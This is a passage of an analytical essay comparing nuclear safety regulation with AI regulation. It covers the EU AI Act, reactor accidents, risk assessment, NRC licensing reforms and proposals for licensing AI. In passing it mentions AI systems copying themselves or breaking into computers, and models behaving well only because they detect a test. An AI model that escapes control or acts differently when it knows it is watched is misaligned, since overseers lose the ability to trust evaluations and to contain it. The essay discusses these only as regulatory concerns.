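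"Appropriate" is much vaguer than 30 seconds and 25 grams of bread. The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail in harmonised standards. These will be voluntary, but most developers will probably follow them because the law will presume that those who do have complied with it. Kaminski and Selbst worry that private organisations will settle questions about fundamental rights with little democratic control.

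Developers also do much of the checking themselves. For most uses in the sensitive areas, including the management of critical infrastructure, a company can do its own conformity assessment. It can also decide that its system is not high-risk, if the system plays only a minor part in a decision and the company documents and registers its reasoning. The reactor model, by contrast, requires a licence.

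Courts are supposed to reinforce these checks by holding manufacturers liable for defective products, as they do for toasters. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, but the EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985. A revised version that expressly includes software, and therefore AI, will cover products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and it didn't fit their draft. They had assumed that one company develops an AI system for a particular purpose and another uses it for that purpose. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so nobody can assign it to a tier. Legislators therefore added separate duties for developers of such models, who must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

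Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The models do not need a conformity assessment. The EU therefore regulates both AI models and the products built with them, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models directly, while national authorities supervise products.

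### Can product-safety law protect rights?

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the Act extends product-safety law to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and to cover a technology used across many industries.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail because the two legal traditions have different structures. In an earlier version, they warned that the Act might deliver too little of both. For example, a safety engineer could reasonably try to reduce toaster fires from one per 930 toasters to one per 100,000 and call the result acceptable. But if a hiring program rejects one applicant in 100,000 because of her race, it still violates her rights. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act also gives her no right to sue the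 developer, so she has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Almada and Petit base their critique of the Act on three familiar problems in technology law. The first is that technology changes faster than law (the pacing problem), as when ChatGPT made the draft outdated. The second is that lawmakers see a new technology through the categories they already have, and legislators had treated AI as a product with one purpose. The third is that institutions keep their original habits, and several countries have given enforcement to agencies whose experience is in product safety.

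These objections give reason to doubt that product-safety law is enough to protect rights, but they are weaker against using it for physical safety, where it has a good record.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. It postpones the rules for AI in the sensitive areas from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Testers can't check AI the way they check appliances until the standards are finished, so some delay was probably unavoidable.

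For AI inside products, the regulation also made three changes of substance:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | The AI Act's high-risk rules applied directly | The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028 |
| Other listed products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The AI Act applied on top of each product's own law | It still applies, but the Commission must limit duties that the product's own law already covers equally well |
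| "Safety component" | A vaguer definition, which risked including harmless features | A part meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure endangers people or property |

Under the new definition, a program that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but one that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten the wait does not. The second program could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

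In March 2026, *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*, from the consumer group BEUC, warned that the European Parliament's negotiating position could remove toys, smartwatches and medical devices from the Act's direct scope. The final law removed only machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says this change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice. Whether removing machinery weakens protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

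The same regulation added a ban that bears on Ng's argument. From December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The ban covers tools intended for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. This is a sensible middle position because developers must guard against foreseeable misuse without having to guarantee that nobody will misuse the tool.

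### Is a sandwich more regulated than AI?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a London audience in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). A British sandwich shop has to register with the local council, keep chilled food cold and let inspectors in. Since 2021 it has also had to list the ingredients on sandwiches it wraps on the premises, with allergens emphasised. Parliament changed the rules after Natasha Ednan-Laperouse, 15, died from an allergic reaction to sesame in a baguette whose wrapper didn't mention it.

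Russell was broadly right at the time. Britain and the United States had no general law on AI safety, although older laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, applied to AI. China already had rules for generative AI. Russell wanted governments to ban certain behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Offending systems would come off the market, and their developers would pay 10% of their annual revenue.

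The EU has since adopted something similar in form. Its authorities can order a banned system off the market, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. But the bans concern uses such as social scoring, not the behaviours that Russell listed. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans but doesn't require a model to pass any test before release.

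The remark is now out of date as a count of the legal duties on a large AI developer in Europe. It still holds for regulators' ability to check safety, which matters more. Food inspectors know which failures to look for and can check a fridge's temperature against a legal limit. Regulators have no comparable measurement for whether an advanced AI model is safe, and Europe's standards for high-risk AI systems are still unfinished.

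## How are nuclear reactors kept safe, and what has that cost?

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote in *Science* that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered almost unlimited energy and required in return "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" (quoted in the blog Nuclear Green, 2010). Someone would have to run the reactors competently for as long as people wanted the power, and guard the waste for longer than most governments have lasted.

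Weinberg was not opposed to nuclear power. He held or shared patents on several early reactors, including the first to use ordinary water, as most power reactors now do. Nuclear Green objects that the molten-salt reactors his laboratory also developed could make the bargain obsolete, but this is untested because no utility runs one commercially.

### Why switching a reactor off is not enough

Inside a reactor's fuel, a neutron hits a uranium nucleus and splits it. This fission releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If an average of one neutron from each fission causes another, the power stays constant. If the average is higher, the power rises. Operators adjust the average with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

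Engineers can control a nuclear reactor only because a little under 1% of its neutrons emerge late, seconds after the fission that led to them. Without these late neutrons, a generation of neutrons would last roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, the power would then grow more than 20,000-fold in a second, too fast for any operator or motor to react. As long as the chain reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going, the same excess takes about a minute to triple the power.

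Pushing all the rods in stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and go on producing heat, known as decay heat. A large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts a day later. Without cooling, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel melts. A reactor therefore needs a way to remove heat for days or longer after shutdown, unlike a toaster, which is safe soon after its cut-off works.

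Engineers keep reactors safe through defence in depth: they place several protections between the hazard and the public so that no single failure causes a disaster. Ceramic fuel pellets trap most of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and in most designs a reinforced concrete containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps and generators protect these barriers, and evacuation plans exist in case they all fail.

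*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, traces the idea in American regulation to a 1973 government safety report. The 1973 report also introduced design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand without harming people or the environment. The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of large AI companies, and Guerra has spent her career in nuclear safety.

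### How an operator gets a licence

Guerra and Khlaaf describe several steps in which an operator has to satisfy the regulator about these protections. The regulator reviews the site and design, then construction, then the tests before operation, and the operator needs a new authorisation at the end of each step. Inspections continue while the plant runs, and the operator needs further approval to dismantle it.

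The operator must analyse what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, and the regulator checks the analysis. In Britain the operator presents the results as a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. In the United States the operator files a safety analysis report, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety.

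The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) outlines the two older routes to a licence under American law. In the two-step route, a company obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence. The one-step route combines the two. A company that takes the two-step route can ruin itself by spending billions on a plant that never runs. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because local officials refused to take part in emergency planning. They believed the island could not be evacuated in time.

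Licences also cover the small amounts of radiation that a plant gives off in normal operation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is free of risk. They set maximum doses, and even below these, operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). "Reasonably" allows for cost, so an operator need not spend a large sum to prevent a trivial dose.

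### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past accidents alone, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. Those rates can be measured because parts such as pumps and valves fail more often.

Suppose a fault stops a reactor's normal cooling once every ten years, and either of two backup pumps can then keep the fuel cool. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in every 100 × 100 = 10,000 times. Since the pumps are needed once every ten years, the core is damaged once every 100,000 years.

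But the pumps may share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a basement that could flood. Suppose a tenth of pump failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once. Such a cause occurs once in 1,000 demands, so it damages the core once in 10,000 years. The remaining failures add slightly to that rate. The table also shows the effect of adding a third identical pump.

| Backup pumps | If all failures are independent | If a tenth of failures disable every pump |
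|---|---|---|
| Two | Once in 100,000 years | About once in 9,300 years |
| Three | Once in 10 million years | About once in 10,000 years |

A third pump makes core damage 100 times rarer if pump failures are independent, but it hardly helps if some failures share a cause. In that case, the engineers would do better to install a different kind of pump in a different building. The estimated risk of core damage depends far more on the assumption about shared causes than on the third pump, and data on shared causes are much harder to collect than data on single pumps.

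A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences, then estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the containment building and how many people would fall ill or die. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full assessment of this kind. Its accident estimates contrast sharply with the public's fears. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Guerra and Khlaaf note that its data were uncertain and that it overlooked several causes of accidents, such as ageing equipment. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979.

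Under safety goals the NRC set in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. NRC staff usually work with two simpler benchmarks of at most one core damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radiation in 100,000. The two pumps with a shared cause would reach the core damage benchmark through one kind of fault alone. None of these figures is a legal limit. American licensing relies heavily on engineering requirements and judgement, so it is less numerical than the phrase "risk below a set limit" suggests.

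The benchmark of core damage once in 10,000 years applies to a single reactor. The world has about 440 power reactors, so if each just met the benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about every 23 years.

### Three accidents

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also misread the water level as too high and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radioactive material, and people nearby received an average dose smaller than that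 of a chest X-ray.

Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that nobody can estimate a plant's risk from its equipment alone, because the operators' training and information matter too. The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment. The Reactor Safety Study had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable, but few people had acted on that finding. Regulators then required better control rooms and training, and American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another.

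At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators carried out a badly planned test in April 1986 with several safety systems switched off. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, which helps them split uranium, so a loss of water stops the chain reaction. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, so the power rose when the water boiled. The control rods had graphite tips, so inserting them to shut down the reactor briefly raised the power further. The reactor exploded, and it had no full containment building.

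About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. A group of United Nations agencies projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Some researchers have counted the rest of Europe as well and projected tens of thousands of deaths. No one can check these projections directly, because the extra cancers would be too few to stand out among cancers from other causes.

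The Fukushima accident of March 2011 resembled the pump example. A magnitude 9 earthquake cut the power station off from the grid, and the running reactors shut down. Backup generators started up and powered the cooling pumps. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled nearly all the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them. Decay heat melted three cores over the following days. One air-cooled generator kept working and prevented meltdowns in the two reactors it could supply.

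Engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the generators at Fukushima before construction began, decades before the accident (Verma and Williams, 2025). No one died of acute radiation sickness, and the Japanese government has attributed one later cancer death to radiation. More than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, many of them elderly patients moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The evacuation was a safety measure, but it killed far more people than the radiation has so far, though radiation doses would have been higher without any evacuation.

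The operating record of American reactors makes it hard to tell whether they meet the NRC's benchmark. They had run for a combined total of almost 4,000 years by the end of 2025, according to the law firm Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), and the only meltdown at a large power reactor in that time was at Three Mile Island. One meltdown in 4,000 years is two and a half times the benchmark rate. But if every reactor had met the benchmark exactly, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would have been about one in three.

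Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores should have been damaged. There have been three major accidents, which is consistent with that rate, but they destroyed five cores because three failed together at Fukushima. An analyst who treats every reactor as independent will miss the risk of one event destroying several cores.

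### Are such accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that better operators would not have solved the underlying problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that two properties make some systems prone to disaster. One is complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a mistake in the exam timetable. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected small failures to combine into a large one now and then, whatever its managers did. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

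Perrow thought that safety devices could make things worse because each adds complexity. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. He also thought that operators need freedom to improvise when a complex system behaves strangely, but must follow central instructions immediately when the system is tightly coupled. He doubted that any organisation could combine the two.

He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, whose risks he thought outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would restrict marine shipping and genetic engineering, where the benefits justified some risk. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air travel, mines and cars, whose operators had stronger reasons to correct their mistakes. A reader can accept his account of how accidents happen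 and still reject these recommendations, because they also depend on how dangerous the alternatives are.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant. They found that these high-reliability organisations trained constantly, encouraged people to report their own errors, and kept spare people and equipment. On a carrier's deck, officers normally gave the orders, but in busy or dangerous periods authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt landings. This comes close to combining central control with local authority, which Perrow thought impossible.

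The later American record supports the Berkeley group up to a point. No large American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and reactors that once ran at less than 60% of their capacity now run at over 90%. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. A steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding in the pressurised water. The acid had been leaking for years, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar pattern in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Even a strictly disciplined military organisation had come closer to disaster than its record suggested and had often failed to learn from the close calls.

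Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow expected accidents to be rare, so a long run without one doesn't disprove his theory. After an accident, the other side can always say that the organisation was not reliable enough. But both sides agree that safety requires continuous effort, as Weinberg had said. The AI Now Institute quotes Guerra, who supports nuclear power, as saying that "it's safe because we make it safe".

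### Deaths from reactors and deaths without them

Reactors have killed far fewer people than the fuels they compete with. Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the EU use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
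| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The differences between the last three are too small to mean much. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred from Chernobyl. Published projections of Chernobyl's eventual death toll run to about 60,000 near the top of the range. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so that toll would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. This is 20 times the figure given here, but still well below the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal. The figures for coal, oil and gas come from European power stations, and dirtier stations elsewhere probably kill more.

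These averages show that closing a reactor can cause deaths if a coal plant replaces it. They do not show that strict safety rules were unnecessary, because the reactors operated under those rules. They also leave out the land that people had to abandon.

After Fukushima, Germany immediately shut almost half its reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, they used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to predict which plants would have run, then compared the prediction with what happened. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear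 power.

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that came from deaths due to air pollution, listed as 1,100 excess deaths in the summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). That implies a value of nearly $8 million for each death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* has a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

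Part of this cost arose because Germany closed nuclear plants before coal plants. It could have closed coal plants first, and fewer people would have died. The comparison also relies on estimates of accident risk, which depend on the kind of assumption that proved wrong at Fukushima. But in the 2019 version, even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal were far below $12 billion.

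Japan shut all its reactors after the accident and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions to examine how the higher prices affected people's health. Prices rose most, by up to 38%, in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

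In an earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that these price rises caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national total would be about 4,500. They concluded that the decision to stop the reactors had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 version reports the increase in deaths but omits this comparison. The result of the comparison depends on the area covered, because the estimate for the 21 cities is below the number of deaths now attributed to the evacuation, while the national extrapolation is well above it.

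### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

If strict rules make reactors too expensive to compete, they may cause the same harm as closing plants, because utilities will burn coal or gas instead. In remarks quoted by The Scientist, Weinberg said that an unlikely accident comes to seem plausible once people discuss it in public, and that American reactors were therefore "loaded down with safety system after safety system". He still praised the openness of the American debate.

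Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries for a 2016 paper in *Energy Policy*. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the builder had finished the plant overnight. In the United States, costs roughly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and completed before the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose more slowly in France and fell in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

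The tripling shows that reactors were already becoming expensive before the rules that followed the 1979 accident, although regulators had added many requirements in the early 1970s. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so licensing does not necessarily raise costs. Korean builders repeated similar designs with the same suppliers, while American utilities ordered many different designs.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs hide the effect of delays because they exclude the interest a utility pays for every extra year of construction. They also objected that the Korean figures came from the industry and that no one had independently audited them. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the Korean decline, but the contrast with the United States is so large that it is probably real.

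In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of American nuclear plants into its components. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

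People who blame regulation can answer that it causes some of the soft costs. If a welder waits half a day for an inspector, the delay appears in the accounts as low productivity. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney goes further and blames ALARA. He argues that if a regulator considers any safety measure reasonable as long as the industry can still afford it, every cost saving allows more requirements, and nuclear power can never become cheap. That would be a misuse of ALARA, since under ALARA a reduction in dose should be worth the money, but an agency that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for cheap electricity could plausibly behave this way.

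Regulation therefore explains some of the rise, but nobody has measured how much. The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, show why the causes are hard to separate. They cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Builders started before the detailed design was complete, then had to redo work and get approval for the changes. Someone could blame the managers for starting early or the rules for slowing each change.

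The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours less regulation, argues that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the old licensing process. That is correct only for reactors that companies started and finished in that period. It leaves out older projects that the NRC licensed in those years, such as Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which began construction in the 1970s and opened in 2016. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand had also given utilities little reason to order reactors.

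### The American overhaul since 2024

A 2019 law directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules for licensing new types of reactors, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 told it to speed up its work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to overhaul its regulations and to make decisions about new reactors within 18 months.

Part 53, the set of rules the 2019 law required, came out in March 2026, more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The older rules mostly assume a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 lets designers use risk analysis to work out what safety and security measures their own reactor needs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half. Part 53's approach is sensible for a small reactor that can cool itself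 without pumps. But it gives more weight to probabilistic risk assessment, which needs failure rates, just when the NRC is assessing designs with little or no operating record to supply them.

Three more rules followed in the autumn:

- Companies may now support their applications with data from demonstration reactors at the energy and defence departments, as Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) explains. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Reuters that the NRC must still reach its own conclusions, because its procedures are "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the two departments.
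- Hearings in which members of the public contest a licence will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should take about a year, where they often used to take several.
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, will concentrate on novel designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

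The change to hearings looks like the least risky of these, because it removes waiting time and leaves the licensing standards unchanged. Narrowing the committee's work is harder to judge. New designs deserve the most attention, but the trouble began with a valve at Three Mile Island and a leak at Davis-Besse, and both were conventional reactors.

The most disputed proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations. The NRC published it on July 1, 2026. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that designers are "trying to hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding is reasonable. The maximum doses would stay the same, but operators would have to take specific precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the maximum.

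*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, an Associated Press report (McDermott, 2026), describes a proposal to raise one emissions standard from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. The maximum for workers would remain 5,000 millirem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2,000.

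Under the linear model, radiation experts usually estimate a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert (100,000 millirem). A year at 25 millirem would then carry a risk of roughly 1 in 80,000, and a year at 5,000 millirem roughly 1 in 400. Removing ALARA therefore matters much more for workers than for neighbours, who have little to fear from the new emissions standard. American workers now receive far less than the maximum, partly because of ALARA. The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low, since work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive.

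Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that she liked some of the proposal. Strict attention to radiation can cause other harms, such as heat stress in a worker who wears a heavy suit and respirator to avoid a tiny dose. But she thought the United States might need to adopt the lower international limit if it drops ALARA. That seems a fair exchange, because a clear, lower limit would resolve the complaint about a moving target and still protect workers.

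A companion proposal would change the rules for almost every stage of a reactor's life. NRC officials say it could save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The two Vogtle reactors went over budget by many times that amount. Faster licensing may bring savings that this estimate omits, but new rules alone are unlikely to make large reactors cheap.

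### How much of this is about AI?

McDermott connects the overhaul to electricity demand from data centres and AI, which is one reason Trump wants to quadruple nuclear output. Another of his May 2025 orders refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". Google, Microsoft and Amazon have made deals with nuclear companies.

But Congress passed the 2019 law three years before ChatGPT appeared, and engineers have argued about ALARA since the 1970s. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted faster licensing to reduce carbon emissions. AI seems to explain the overhaul's urgency and much of the private money better than it explains the content of the rules. New reactors are also a poor match for AI companies' demand for power. Guerra and Khlaaf report that these companies want 5 to 50 extra gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to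 20 years to develop.

Guerra and Khlaaf object most strongly to the NRC's loss of independence. Since February 2025 the White House has reviewed the agency's regulations, and Trump told it to consult the energy and defence departments, which both want reactors built quickly, about radiation limits. The United States separated nuclear promotion from safety regulation in the 1970s because one agency had struggled to do both, which supports their objection. An 18-month deadline adds to the pressure, because it applies even to a design with no safety record.

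They also argue, less persuasively, that the benefits no longer justify the risk if the electricity goes to data centres instead of homes. If a reactor didn't supply a data centre, a gas plant might, and people living nearby would breathe the plant's pollution whether its electricity went to data centres or homes. Whether AI is a good use of the electricity is a separate question from whether the reactor is safe.

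Some companies want to use AI to draft the long documents that applicants submit for licensing. In AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, Guerra and Khlaaf call for a federal ban, mainly because language models make factual mistakes. Much of their evidence for this is out of date. For example, they cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and current models are far more capable.

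Their better argument is that the operator writes a safety case partly to understand the plant, and engineers who only check a machine's draft may approve it without gaining that understanding. This could matter years later, if a valve sticks and the people in the control room have to work out what is happening. The argument does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a December 2025 talk in which Rian Bahran, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, described AI that would help to design, license and run reactors. One of his slides predicted less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", though he said that humans would stay "in the loop". Automation could well prevent some errors like those at Three Mile Island. But Guerra, who was in the audience, told 404 Media that she worried about small AI mistakes cascading,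 and about people losing the knowledge they would need to step in.

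## What would it mean to regulate AI like a nuclear reactor?

A utility cannot start a reactor until a regulator accepts its evidence that the plant is safe enough. An AI company in the United States or Europe can usually release a model once its own managers are satisfied. China's regulators review chatbots before public release, but mainly for forbidden content. If AI were regulated like a reactor, a developer could not build or release certain models until it had shown an outside authority that they were very unlikely to cause a disaster.

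### Why some people want AI licences

In ordinary software, such as a tax program, an auditor can check that a required deduction is applied by finding the line of code that does it. A large language model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, argue that regulators therefore cannot audit such systems directly against a rulebook. They still think it worth adapting the approach that works in aviation and nuclear power, where the law gives oversight to an expert agency. They want one authority that can license developers, demand details of their training data and models, and intervene quickly.

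Judge and colleagues also ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, yet they accept that nobody can specify or analyse today's deep learning systems in that way. They propose containing the risks of opaque models for now and supporting research into designs that allow proofs. Until that research succeeds, the agency would have to accept weaker evidence or refuse every application for a powerful model.

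Heidy Khlaaf wants AI systems that discriminate or help attackers today to be regulated as rigorously as nuclear plants. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf points out that nuclear regulators control each component of a plant, even the concrete, because small faults can combine into large ones. The essay illustrates this with the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A small timing bug had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't notice their power lines failing. Khlaaf thinks that a company that can't control the present harms of AI has no technical basis for promising to control larger ones.

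In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed "affirmative safety", under which AI developers would bear the same burden of proof as reactor operators. Hatz describes this principle as a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Evidence from outputs alone would be too weak, since a model's good behaviour may be the result of it having detected a test.

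David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead whose views Chen reported, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn redundancy and slow planning from industries that already practise them. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models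 don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

The nuclear industry also learned from its failures, such as Three Mile Island. Robinson's argument is stronger as a claim about how large a failure a company can safely learn from. Reactor engineers try to learn from failures such as a stuck valve while a containment building limits the harm, and he doubts that AI companies have built anything equivalent.

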